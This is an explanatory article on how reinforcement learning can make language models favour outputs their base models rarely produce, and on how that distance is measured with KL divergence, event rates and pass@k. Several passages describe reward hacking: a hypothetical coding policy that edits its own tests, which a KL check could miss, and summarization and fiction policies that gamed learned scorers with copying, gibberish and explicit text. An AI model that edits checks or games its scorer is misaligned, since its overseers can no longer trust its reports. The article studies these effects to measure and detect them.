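# Evidence that reinforcement-learned policies produce outputs their base models almost never sample

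## How reinforcement learning changes what a model is likely to say

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a model produces outputs, a scorer grades them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, after the models have learned to predict text from large collections of human writing. The training changes how probable each output is, so a trained model can favour text or behaviour that the starting model would hardly ever produce. Researchers disagree about how often that happens. Many experiments suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes the starting model's occasional outputs common, but in other experiments researchers report outputs that the starting model did not produce in as many samples as they could practically draw.

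The best-known unlikely output of a trained system is the 37th move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo won the match four games to one. It contained a neural network trained to predict human players' moves, which gave the 37th move a probability of about one in 10,000. Google, DeepMind's owner, published that figure after the match as the chance that a human would have played the move. The move turned out to be strong, and Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, still treats it as the moment when AI techniques looked ready for scientific problems.

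However, a search chose the move, not the network that gave it such low odds. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the mechanism in an earlier version of the program. The network trained on human games gives each legal move a prior probability. The search then simulates many continuations, at each step following the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus that is proportional to the prior and shrinks with every visit. A second network, the value network, and quick playouts to the end of the game are used to evaluate the positions that the search reaches. AlphaGo plays the move that the search visited most. An improbable move starts with a tiny bonus, but the search visits it more often if its evaluations are high.

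Reinforcement learning contributed only indirectly to Move 37. Silver and colleagues trained a copy of the network by self-play, and the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. But the original, trained on human games, worked better inside the search, presumably because human players spread their choices over several promising moves. The self-play copy was used to generate the games from which the value network learned. Move 37 therefore shows that search and evaluation can select a move to which the policy network gave a very low probability, without changing that probability. It does not settle whether training can make a one-in-10,000 output the usual one.

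### Probabilities over whole outputs

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The new token is added to the text and the process repeats. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training code works with the logarithm of that product, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities, as Lambert explains in *Regularization*.

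The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about one in 38,000. Because any particular long answer is rare, it is more useful to ask about classes of outputs, such as correct solutions or programs that edit their own tests. The probability of a class is the sum of its members' probabilities. If all the members earn the same score, the same arithmetic describes how training changes the probability of a class and of a single output. The last stage of the network gives every token a probability above zero, so a standard language model can in principle produce any text, though some texts would take longer to appear than any experiment could run.

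The base model is the model before the reinforcement-learning run in question. It has often already been trained on example conversations. A model trained only on initial text prediction is called a pretrained model. The policy is the model during the reinforcement-learning run, treated as a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. At the first step, the policy and the base model are identical.

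### The training loop

*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) divides the usual training procedure into four steps. First, the algorithm picks a batch of prompts, such as mathematics problems. Second, the current policy generates several complete responses, or rollouts, to each prompt. Third, a scorer gives each rollout a numerical reward. Finally, the algorithm normalizes the rewards and adjusts the model's weights.

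The scorer can be a program that checks an answer, runs tests or reads a timer, in which case the score is called a programmatic reward. It can also be a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to approximate human judgement. Both produce a proxy reward, which is the score that training maximizes and may differ from what the designers wanted.

Normalization turns each rollout's reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rollouts it is compared with. GRPO, the most popular algorithm for programmatic rewards, compares rollouts that answer the same prompt. If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25, so a correct rollout gets an advantage of +0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25. (The original GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards.) The weight update then makes the tokens in correct rollouts more probable and those in wrong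 rollouts less probable. When all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero, so their rewards don't change the weights.

That last property comes from the normalization, and other choices are possible. Heckel and colleagues tested weightings that give wrong answers a negative advantage even when the whole group has failed. These weightings raised a 3-billion-parameter model from solving about 2.5% of arithmetic puzzles to about 80%, against 74% for GRPO. However, making wrong answers less likely does not direct the freed probability toward correct ones. On school mathematics, a different pretrained model began at 1.3%, and most groups contained no correct answer. The researchers switched the failure signal off for the first 50 to 100 steps because it would have dominated the updates.

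### Choosing from a fixed distribution and sampling from a moving one

Best-of-n is the natural comparison. It draws n samples from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score, so the scorer serves, in the words of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), "as a reranker rather than as a training objective". Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that the procedure returns a given output y when no two outputs have the same score:

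F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

Here F(y) is the probability that a single sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The difference between them is the probability of y under the base model, so best-of-n can multiply an output's probability by at most n. An output with probability one in a million that outscores everything else is selected in about 0.1% of best-of-1,000 draws. To select it half the time, n has to be about 693,000.

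Reinforcement learning starts with the same procedure of sampling outputs and scoring them, but then uses the scores to update the model's weights. Each later round samples from the policy updated in the previous round, so gains multiply from round to round.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how much this carrying-over matters. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles, which let them fix in advance how often a model would try a given action. In the puzzles a key usually opens a chest, but in a few games the lock has changed and only a second tool, such as a hammer, will work. After two failures with the key, switching tools is more likely to work, but they made that switch rare in the training games. They then gave reinforcement learning a fixed budget of attempts, and either spent it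 on one uninterrupted run or restarted from the base model partway through. With one uninterrupted run, 9 of 10 seeds learned to switch. When the same budget was split into two, four and eight runs, the number fell to 7, 5 and 3. Such a split would make no difference for best-of-n, because every sample comes from the same distribution.

### The idealized update

Theory gives the compounding a simple form. Suppose that every output has its own adjustable number, and that the algorithm knows each output's advantage exactly. One standard method, the natural policy gradient, then updates the policy as follows:

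new probability = old probability × exp(step size × advantage) ÷ Z

Z is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to one. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out that this is the multiplicative-weights rule, already well known in online learning theory. Outputs with above-average scores become more likely and the rest become less likely, but no output that starts with a positive probability reaches zero in a finite number of steps, as *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) notes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that GRPO with error-free rewards reduces to what it calls "pure selection", the same mathematics that biologists use for competing types in a population. In theory, then, an optimizer that shifts its distribution is repeatedly selecting among its own outputs.

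The rule is easiest to follow in odds, the probability of an output divided by the probability of everything else. Z cancels, and each step multiplies the odds by a factor that depends only on the step size and the gap in advantage. The following figures are illustrative and don't come from the cited papers. If an output starts with a probability of one in a million and its odds grow by 10% a step, it reaches a probability of one half when 1.1 to the power t equals a million, which gives t = ln(1,000,000) ÷ ln(1.1), or about 145 steps. An observer would notice little for most of that time, because the output still appears only about once in a thousand samples after 72 steps and takes about 97 steps to reach 1%. It then takes about 48 more steps to reach 50%.

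Growth of 10% per step is a moderate assumption. GRPO limits how much one update can raise a rollout's probability, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) puts that limit at a factor of about 1.2 for a simplified version of GRPO. At 20% per step, the same increase would take 76 steps.

A real run learns only from its rollouts, so it is wrong to assume that the algorithm has access to the advantage of outputs it has not sampled. At 1,000 samples a step, an output with probability one in a million first appears after about 1,000 steps on average, and the chance that it appears in the first 145 is about 13%. Until it appears, nothing in the rewards singles it out. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, for a model with only two possible responses, one right and one wrong, GRPO leaves the policy unchanged until the first group that contains both.

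Experiments also show that training can stall when the base model rarely or never succeeds. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried four methods on a synthetic task that the base model never solved. None earned any reward, although two ran for about five times as long as the others. All four learned the task in a setting where the base model succeeded about 20% of the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports on a 14-billion-parameter model trained on real software bugs. After 146 steps, the mean reward was flat at about 0.18, only about 5% of rollouts passed any test, and the model had gained no new ability to fix bugs. Rare success was probably not the only cause, because the run also had only about 280 problems to learn from.

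Further training can make a good but rare output even rarer. While that output goes unsampled, common outputs that earn some reward become more likely, and since probabilities must add up to one, this can lower the rare output's probability. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues observed this directly in runs that never learned to switch tools, where training removed between a quarter and a half of the small probability that the base model had given the switch. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a toy model, where training first reinforces answers that are already likely. The paper argues that long training may later make the unlikely answers more probable, once the likely ones have converged.

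### Four routes to a rare output

If a policy comes to favour an output its base model almost never produced, something must have led training towards that output. There are four possible causes, and a single run can involve several of them.

Reinforcement learning can amplify a rare output that turns up by chance and earns a high reward, but one lucky sample is seldom enough. In the puzzle world of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the best predictor of whether a run would learn the switch was the number of groups expected to contain at least one successful switch, computed from the base model before training. About 10 such groups gave a one-in-ten chance, about 35 gave even odds and about 80 gave nine in ten. None of 90 runs learned the switch when it made up 1 in 232 or fewer of the relevant decisions in the training games. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232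 level learned it, so the earlier failures at that level reflected a shortage of samples rather than a limit on discovery. By the same count, a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original budget for even odds. The threshold of 35 is specific to these small models and this setup, and the authors do not expect the number itself to carry over.

Reinforcement learning can make a rare output more likely by rewarding a more common behaviour that leads to it. Suppose a one-in-a-million output consists of two moves, where the first has a probability of one in a thousand and the second has the same probability once the first has happened. At 1,000 samples per training step, the first move appears about once a step. If it earns reward by itself and its odds grow by 10% a step, its probability reaches one half in about 73 steps, and the full sequence then appears about once every two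 steps. For example, a coding policy might earn reward for opening the test file, because reading the tests helps it write correct code. It could then edit the tests with one more command.

With **partial credit**, the score rises as an output gets closer to the target. For example, a program that passes three tests out of ten receives 0.3. Reward models grade everything on a continuous scale, so almost any small change of wording can raise or lower the score slightly. The credit has to come from the scorer. Two of the methods that failed in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* tried to estimate partial credit by continuing each unfinished solution many times and counting how often the continuations succeeded. No continuation ever succeeded, so the estimates gave the policy no signal to learn from.

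A language model uses the same weights for every output, so training on one prompt can transfer to others by changing the probabilities of their outputs. The idealized update omits this effect because it treats every output separately. In one run of the puzzle experiment, the policy never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine rules during training. The probability of switching on that rule still rose by 93 percentage points, because the policy had learned from the other rules to change tools after a failure. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the rules, 53 on all nine, and only 19 on some of them. The nine rules share one pattern, which makes transfer easy, so these results don't establish how far it reaches between less similar tasks.

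Reinforcement learning could plausibly have found a behaviour by chance only if the base model's rate of producing it, multiplied by the number of samples in the run, is at least a handful. If that product is far below one and the policy learned the behaviour anyway, then an intermediate step, partial credit or transfer must have led to it, and checkpoints saved during training should show something related becoming common first.

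### What a penalty for leaving the base model allows

Many training runs subtract a penalty for drifting from the base model. The algorithm then maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence from the base model

where the KL divergence is, roughly, how much more probable the policy makes its own outputs than the base model does, on a logarithmic scale, and β sets the price of each unit. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what goes wrong without the penalty. The best possible policy then puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best possible policy is

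base probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Up to a constant, the objective equals −β times the KL divergence between the policy and this target distribution. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when the policy equals the target. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces how control theorists and then language-model researchers rediscovered it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that it holds for both human-preference and programmatic rewards.

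*Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the result of repeated updates as the initial probability times the exponential of the summed steps, which explains the resemblance to the idealized update. Running unpenalized training for longer therefore has much the same effect as lowering β in penalized training. For a reward gap of one, the 145 steps in the earlier example correspond to a β of about 0.07.

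The formula limits how probable a rare output can become. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the largest possible factor is exp(10), about 22,000, and Z is at least 1, so an output with a base probability of one in a million stays under 2.3% even with the maximum reward. If β is 0.05, the largest factor is exp(20), about 485 million. The same output can then take more than 99% of the probability if it scores 1 and everything else scores 0, but only about 2% if everything else scores 0.5. The result depends on the difference in reward divided by β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

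This describes where penalized training would end with unlimited sampling. It doesn't show whether a real run would find the output, and the penalty makes finding it harder. With a strong penalty, the runs of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues needed about one and a half times as many successful groups.

Current training often omits the penalty that imposes this ceiling. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, reports a default β of 0.05 in the open-source training library open-instruct, but also lists recent systems trained without the penalty, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Lambert's group tried a small penalty while training an agent to work at a computer's command line. The penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set β to zero.

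## How the distance from the base model is measured

Probabilities shrink so quickly with length that a low probability alone does not make an output unusual. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, sampled answers to mathematics problems from a small reasoning model. The answers averaged 10,422 tokens. The spread of the model's token probabilities corresponded to a typical token probability of about 0.64, which gives a whole answer a probability of roughly 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ under the same model that wrote it. To show that a policy favours text its base model almost never samples, researchers have to compare the text's probability with what the base model gives its own outputs, or count how often the base model produces anything of the same kind.

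### Surprisal and perplexity

Surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of a probability, measured in nats. A token with probability one half has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and a one-in-a-million token has 13.8. The surprisal of an output is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, because their probabilities multiply. Entropy is the average surprisal of a model's own outputs. It measures how varied they are, and is zero for a model that always writes the same text.

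Perplexity is e raised to the average surprisal per token. Text with a perplexity of 8 is as hard to predict, on average, as a series of choices among eight equally likely tokens.

A researcher with access to the base model's probabilities can score any text this way, even text the model would almost never produce. Wu and colleagues did this for ProRL, a policy trained by long reinforcement learning from the same small reasoning model. They scored solutions by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school contest, that neither ProRL nor its base model had solved. The solutions had a perplexity of 8.76 under the base model and 14.91 under ProRL, or 2.2 and 2.7 nats per token, so training had made them even less likely. Some of that surprisal probably comes from Claude's writing style rather than its mathematics, and perplexity can't separate the two.

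Isolated oddities also have little effect on perplexity. A single one-in-a-million word in a 1,000-token answer adds only about 0.014 nats to the average surprisal and about 1.4% to the perplexity, so finding odd vocabulary requires checking the surprisal of individual tokens. Surprisal measures the probability of only one exact wording. The base model may have billions of other ways to express the same idea, so scoring one wording gives only a minimum for the probability of expressing the idea at all.

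### KL divergence and its two parts

The KL divergence compares the two models' probabilities on the policy's own outputs:

KL = average over policy outputs y of [ln policy(y) − ln base(y)]

It equals the average surprisal of the policy's outputs under the base model minus the policy's entropy, an identity that the RLHF Book's *Q&A 2* gives in terms of code lengths. Adding and subtracting the base model's entropy splits it into two parts:

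KL = (surprisal of policy outputs under the base model − base entropy) + (base entropy − policy entropy)

The left-hand bracket is the extra surprisal, or how much less probable the policy's outputs are under the base model than the base model's own outputs. The right-hand bracket is the lost variety, or how much less varied the policy's outputs are than the base model's. Either bracket can be negative, but their sum is always at least zero.

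The table below gives figures, in nats per text, for four imaginary policies that write texts of 200 tokens. The base model has an entropy of 1 nat per token, or 200 nats per text.

| Policy | Surprisal under the base model | Policy entropy | Extra surprisal | Lost variety | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes one text, at 0.5 nats per token | 100 | 0 | −100 | 200 | 100 |
| Writes ordinary text with half the variety | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
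| Writes slightly odd text, at 1.5 nats per token, with full variety | 300 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Writes gibberish, at 6 nats per token, with full variety | 1,200 | 200 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The policy that always writes one text has a KL of 100, yet the base model gives that text a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is e¹⁰⁰ times the probability of a typical base-model output. The base model would still write that exact text only once in about 10⁴³ samples, so a search for exact matches would wrongly suggest that the text is unlike the base model's output. The gibberish policy writes texts that are e¹⁰⁰⁰ times less probable than the base model's typical output. Since three very different policies share a KL of 100, a published KL value is little help in judging how strange a policy's outputs are unless the surprisal or the entropy is also reported.

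Reinforcement learning does not always reduce variety, and the result depends on whether variety is measured per token, per response or across final answers. Wu and colleagues compared five trained policies with the models they started from. Entropy per token fell in three of them, but it rose from 0.44 to 0.52 nats in ProRL and from 0.18 to 0.29 nats in a larger policy, DAPO-32B. ProRL's average response also shrank from 10,422 to 6,479 tokens, and multiplying the averages suggests that its entropy per response fell by about a quarter. DAPO-32B's average response grew from 1,426 to 4,989 tokens, and the same rough calculation suggests that its entropy per response rose more than fivefold. Final answers became less varied in all five policies, including the two whose entropy per token rose.

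KL divergence changes when the two models swap places, so it is not a true distance. As Lambert explains, averaging over the policy's outputs penalizes the policy for writing what the base model would not. Averaging over the base model's outputs penalizes it for dropping what the base model would write. Suppose a policy raises the probability of some behaviour from one in a million to one half and scales down all other outputs in proportion. The KL divergence is 6.2 nats when averaged over the policy's outputs, but only 0.69 when averaged over the base model's. The behaviour hardly ever appears among the base model's outputs, so the second figure reflects only that everything else has become half as likely.

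Averaging the KL divergence over the policy's outputs is the right choice for studying new behaviour, while averaging it over the base model's outputs is better for studying forgetting. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the average over the base model's outputs closely tracked the loss of performance on earlier tasks (R² = 0.96).

### How a few nats can hide a large change of behaviour

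The figure of 6.2 nats comes from sorting outputs into two groups. Let c be the base model's rate of some event, such as editing the tests, and let p be the policy's rate. The KL divergence is then exactly

p ln(p ÷ c) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − c)) + p × (KL among outputs with the event) + (1 − p) × (KL among outputs without it)

The last two terms can't be negative, so the distance is at least the sum of the first two. For c = 0.000001 and p = 0.5, that sum is ½ ln(500,000) + ½ ln(0.5), or 6.56 − 0.35 = 6.2 nats. Raising the event's probability from one in a million to 99% takes at least 13.6 nats. Wu and colleagues prove that a policy reaches the minimum only if it multiplies the probabilities of all outputs with the event by one constant and those of all other outputs by another. The KL-penalized optimum has the same form.

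A KL divergence of 6.2 nats can be enough to turn a one-in-a-million behaviour into one that happens half the time, but spread over 200 tokens it is only 0.03 nats per token. For comparison, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) reports a KL divergence of 6.76 nats from the original model after fine-tuning GPT-2, a small model, to write positive film reviews. The fine-tuning method learned from pairs of better and worse outputs, not through reinforcement learning. Averaging over prompts can make a change even harder to detect, because a behaviour that changes this much on one prompt in a hundred adds only 0.06 nats to the average.

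Practitioners watch the KL divergence during training and usually treat a very large value as a sign of a bug or a broken model, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*. This check would catch the gibberish policy in the table, but it could easily miss a coding policy that writes ordinary programs and then adds one unusual command to edit the tests.

Best-of-n reaches the same event rate at about 693,000 samples. Researchers often calculate its KL divergence as ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n, which gives 12.4 nats here, but Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound. If the score records only whether the event occurred, and the procedure breaks ties at random, the true value is 6.2 nats. In their own example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. The true KL never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula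 is nearly correct when every output has its own score and is so improbable that n samples rarely include a repeat. Studies that plot reward against KL can overstate how far best-of-n moves from the base model if they use the formula outside those conditions.

With 1,000 samples, the upper limit means that best-of-n selection from a fixed distribution can't move more than 5.9 nats from the base model. Reaching a KL of 100 nats would take more than 10⁴³ samples, whereas a policy can reach it through ordinary training updates by learning to repeat one fluent text.

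### Estimating the KL divergence from samples

Calculating the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible text, so researchers estimate it from samples. The simplest estimator, K1, draws texts from the policy and averages the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the base model's. K1 is correct on average, but the logarithm is negative for any text that is more probable under the base model, so a small sample can produce a negative estimate even though the KL divergence is never negative.

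John Schulman proposed a popular alternative, K3, in 2020. If r is the base model's probability for a sampled text divided by the policy's, the two estimators average these quantities:

K1 = −ln r

K3 = r − 1 − ln r

K3 is never negative. In theory, r averages to 1 over the policy's samples, so adding r − 1 doesn't change the expected value. In practice it can add a lot of noise, because r is very large for text that is likely under the base model but very unlikely under the policy. In their film-review experiment, Amini and colleagues got 6.76 nats with K1, with a standard deviation of 0.16, and 6.28 nats with K3, with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute the noise to occasional negative reviews, which the base model had often produced, and the low average to numerical instability in computing r.

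Missing the rare samples would also lower K3. Suppose the base model produces one kind of text half the time and the policy produces it only once in a million samples. Those texts should contribute 0.5 to the average of r, but a sample of 4,000 will almost certainly contain none of them, so K3 will be about half a nat too low.

Amini and colleagues propose an estimator that computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, over the whole vocabulary, at each position in a sampled text, instead of using only the sampled token. The estimate is never negative and never noisier than K1. In their experiment, it was 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.11.

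Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, nevertheless describe K3 as less noisy than K1, probably because they apply K3 to each token separately and add up the results, whereas Amini and colleagues apply it to whole texts. The ratio for one token usually stays near 1, but 200 ratios of 1.05 multiply to about 17,000.

These estimators also need samples from the right distribution. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that if the tokens come from any other source, the result does not estimate the KL divergence in either direction. A researcher makes this mistake by sampling at one temperature and scoring at another.

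Even a good estimate of the KL divergence can change the weights in the wrong direction during training. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) points out that many implementations add up a penalty token by token and ignore how each token affects later ones. Shah and colleagues show that putting K1 directly in the training loss does not, on average, move the policy towards the base model. Putting K3 in the loss, as GRPO usually does, does move it towards the base model, but at each token it penalizes the KL divergence averaged over the base model's choices instead of the policy's.

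The difference matters for rare outputs. If the base model produces an output once in a million samples, and only that output earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0, the best policy under the intended penalty with a β of 0.1 produces it about 2% of the time. If that output is a single token and the penalty is averaged over the base model's choices instead, the best policy produces it about 90% of the time. A reported β therefore doesn't show how strongly a run constrained its policy unless the report also states how the code applied the penalty. Putting K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient when the samples come from the current policy, and Shah and colleagues found that it also produced better models than K3 in the loss.

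### Event rates and the evidence of zero

An event rate is the share of sampled outputs that belong to a stated class. It measures behaviour directly and ignores wording, but it depends on a checker that recognizes the class. When Wu and colleagues tested models on puzzles, the base model often gave its answer in a form the checker rejected. Asked for the prime factors of 561, for example, it might write "561 =" before the factors. The researchers clarified the prompts and made the checker more tolerant. Otherwise, the comparison would have counted learning a format as learning to solve the puzzle.

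Observing no events in a sample puts an upper limit on the event rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is s, then n independent samples all miss the event with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for s gives the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, which is just under ln(20) ÷ n, or about 3 ÷ n. Wu and colleagues calculate that zero successes in 8,192 samples are compatible with a rate of up to 0.037%, about one in 2,700. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million samples with no successes.

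Reinforcement learning can easily find a behaviour by chance if the base model produces it once in 2,700 samples. If that rate held across the training prompts, a run with 1,000 samples per step would produce the behaviour about once every three steps. A base model that fails 8,192 times in a row could therefore still have produced the first successes that training amplified.

The 3 ÷ n bound holds only for the prompt, temperature and tools used in the test. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before sampling. Wu and colleagues used 0.6, at which a one-in-a-million alternative to a nearly certain token drops to one in ten billion. They also used top-p sampling, keeping only the likeliest tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, which would remove that alternative altogether. Tools can matter just as much, since an agent that can't write files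 can't edit its tests. Pooling prompts gives a tighter bound only on their average rate. Zero events in 100 samples on each of 100 prompts limits the average rate to about 0.03%, but the rate on any particular prompt only to about 3%.

Without such truncation, the softmax, the network's last stage, gives every text a probability above zero. Researchers who describe a solution as outside the base model's support can therefore only mean that its probability is below some sampling resolution. Wu and colleagues make the resolution explicit by counting a question as accessible only if the chance of a correct answer exceeds a threshold. Whether a result counts as discovery depends on how many samples the researchers draw, because an event with a rate of 1 ÷ n turns up at least once in n samples about 63% of the time, and an event ten times rarer about 10% of the time.

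Scoring can supplement sampling when the base model's probabilities are available. The summed probabilities of known examples give a lower limit on the event rate, though for long texts it is usually far too low to be useful. If the policy produces the behaviour often, importance sampling can give a better estimate of the base model's rate by averaging r over the policy's samples and counting those without the behaviour as zero. This does not require the base model to produce the event during sampling. However, it can miss versions of the behaviour that the policy rarely writes, and a few huge values of r can dominate the average, as they do in K3.

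### Success within k attempts

Pass@k applies the same reasoning to solving problems. It is the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct, which for a success rate of s is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) describes it as a principal metric for generated programs and gives the standard estimator:

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here n is the number of samples drawn, c is the number of correct samples, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this estimator is correct on average, whereas substituting the observed success rate c/n for s in 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ gives results that are too low. With 1 correct sample out of 10 and k = 5, the estimator gives 0.50 and the substitution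 gives 0.41.

At large k, pass@k tests whether a model can reach a solution at all, but it doesn't show how easily. Success rates of 1% and 90% both give a pass@1,000 of almost exactly 1, so two models can tie even though training has changed the probability of success ninetyfold. Two models can also have similar averages over many problems while solving different ones, so Wu and colleagues compare successes question by question.

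A model can also reach the right answer by luck when it is sampled many times. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@8,192 above 99.9%. Real models don't guess uniformly, but Wu and colleagues caution that a checker may look only at the final answer, and that even rare false acceptances can affect results at large sampling budgets. A base model's success at very large k is therefore weak evidence that it could produce the reasoning, unless someone checks the reasoning in the successful samples.

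### Indirect measures

Outsiders often can't score a commercial model's text against its base model, because the company has not released the base model. One substitute is to compare the model's word frequencies with those in ordinary writing. If a word appears once per million words in ordinary writing and 1,000 times per million in the model's reasoning, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9 nats. Part of any excess comes from the task, however, because a base model working through a mathematics problem will also use words such as "therefore" more than newspapers do.

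Another substitute is legibility, which researchers test by checking whether a second model can follow or use the text, as in a controlled experiment on language drift. Poor legibility can indicate a private vocabulary, but legibility doesn't measure how likely the base model is to produce the text. Even a capable second model may understand text that the base model would almost never write, or fail to understand specialist notation that the base model wrote often.

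Simple counts can detect cruder changes, such as repeated text, switches of language and excessive special characters, which Lambert lists among the signs that training has gone too far. An abrupt switch of language usually has high surprisal where it occurs, but repeated text soon becomes very probable because language models tend to predict that a loop will continue. A single test for improbable text would therefore detect the language switch but miss the repetition.

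### Which model counts as the base

All of these measures depend on the choice of base model. Lambert notes that the reference model in a KL penalty can even be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues compared ProRL with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model that learned by imitating the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model trained with reinforcement learning. Habits that DeepSeek-R1 gained from reinforcement learning can therefore count as base-model behaviour in the comparison. If ProRL stays close to the distilled model, that shows little about how far reinforcement learning in total has moved ProRL from a pretrained model.

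ProRL's training also reset the reference model periodically, so the penalty no longer measured the distance from the original model. Distances measured in stages don't add up to the total distance. Suppose one run raises a behaviour's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, and a later run raises it to one half. The minimum KL divergences for the two runs are 0.006 and 2.8 nats, which add up to less than half of the 6.2 nats between the first model and the last. To measure the total change, a researcher has to score the final policy's outputs under the original model.

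## Summaries optimized against a learned model of human preference

OpenAI researchers' models produced strange, high-scoring text as soon as the researchers began training language models on human preferences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. People chose the best of four outputs, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning raised the policy's score under that model.

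The researchers subtracted a KL penalty from each score to keep the outputs varied and close to the kind of text for which the reward model gave valid scores. The style tasks also depended on the penalty for coherence, because the instructions asked labelers to judge only style.

To show what the KL penalty prevented, the researchers ran the cheerful-writing task without it, using a classifier of product reviews in place of human judgement. In six samples, two for each of three passages, the policy wrote the same string of repeated words. The classifier rated its outputs 99.97% likely to be positive. When the researchers added an entropy bonus, the six samples differed from one another but were still gibberish, and the policy scored just as high. The paper doesn't report the strings' probability under the base model, but a model trained on novels would hardly ever write them. A policy can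 reach a high KL just by losing variety, but that doesn't explain why the text was still gibberish after some variety had returned.

With the penalty, the text read normally. Runs with the same β ended at quite different KL values, so the researchers adjusted β during training to target a KL of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for cheerful writing, over continuations of 24 tokens. Fluent text can still be very unlike what the base model would write after a given passage. In one run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward while training still favoured natural language. The researchers had told labelers to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only sexually explicit text, even after innocent openings.

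After training with 60,000 human labels, the summarization policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Training sharpened an existing behavior, since the base model already copied occasionally. About 1.3% of the base model's Reddit summaries began with the first three words of the post, and training raised that to 28.3%. The labelers had instructions to reward accuracy, and copied sentences are usually accurate. They preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were checking for copying because it was quick.

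### The overoptimized summarizer

A year later, several of the same researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts again and supervised their labelers more closely. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started from base models that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries. They trained a reward model on labelers' comparisons of pairs of summaries, then trained policies against it with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned by imitation.

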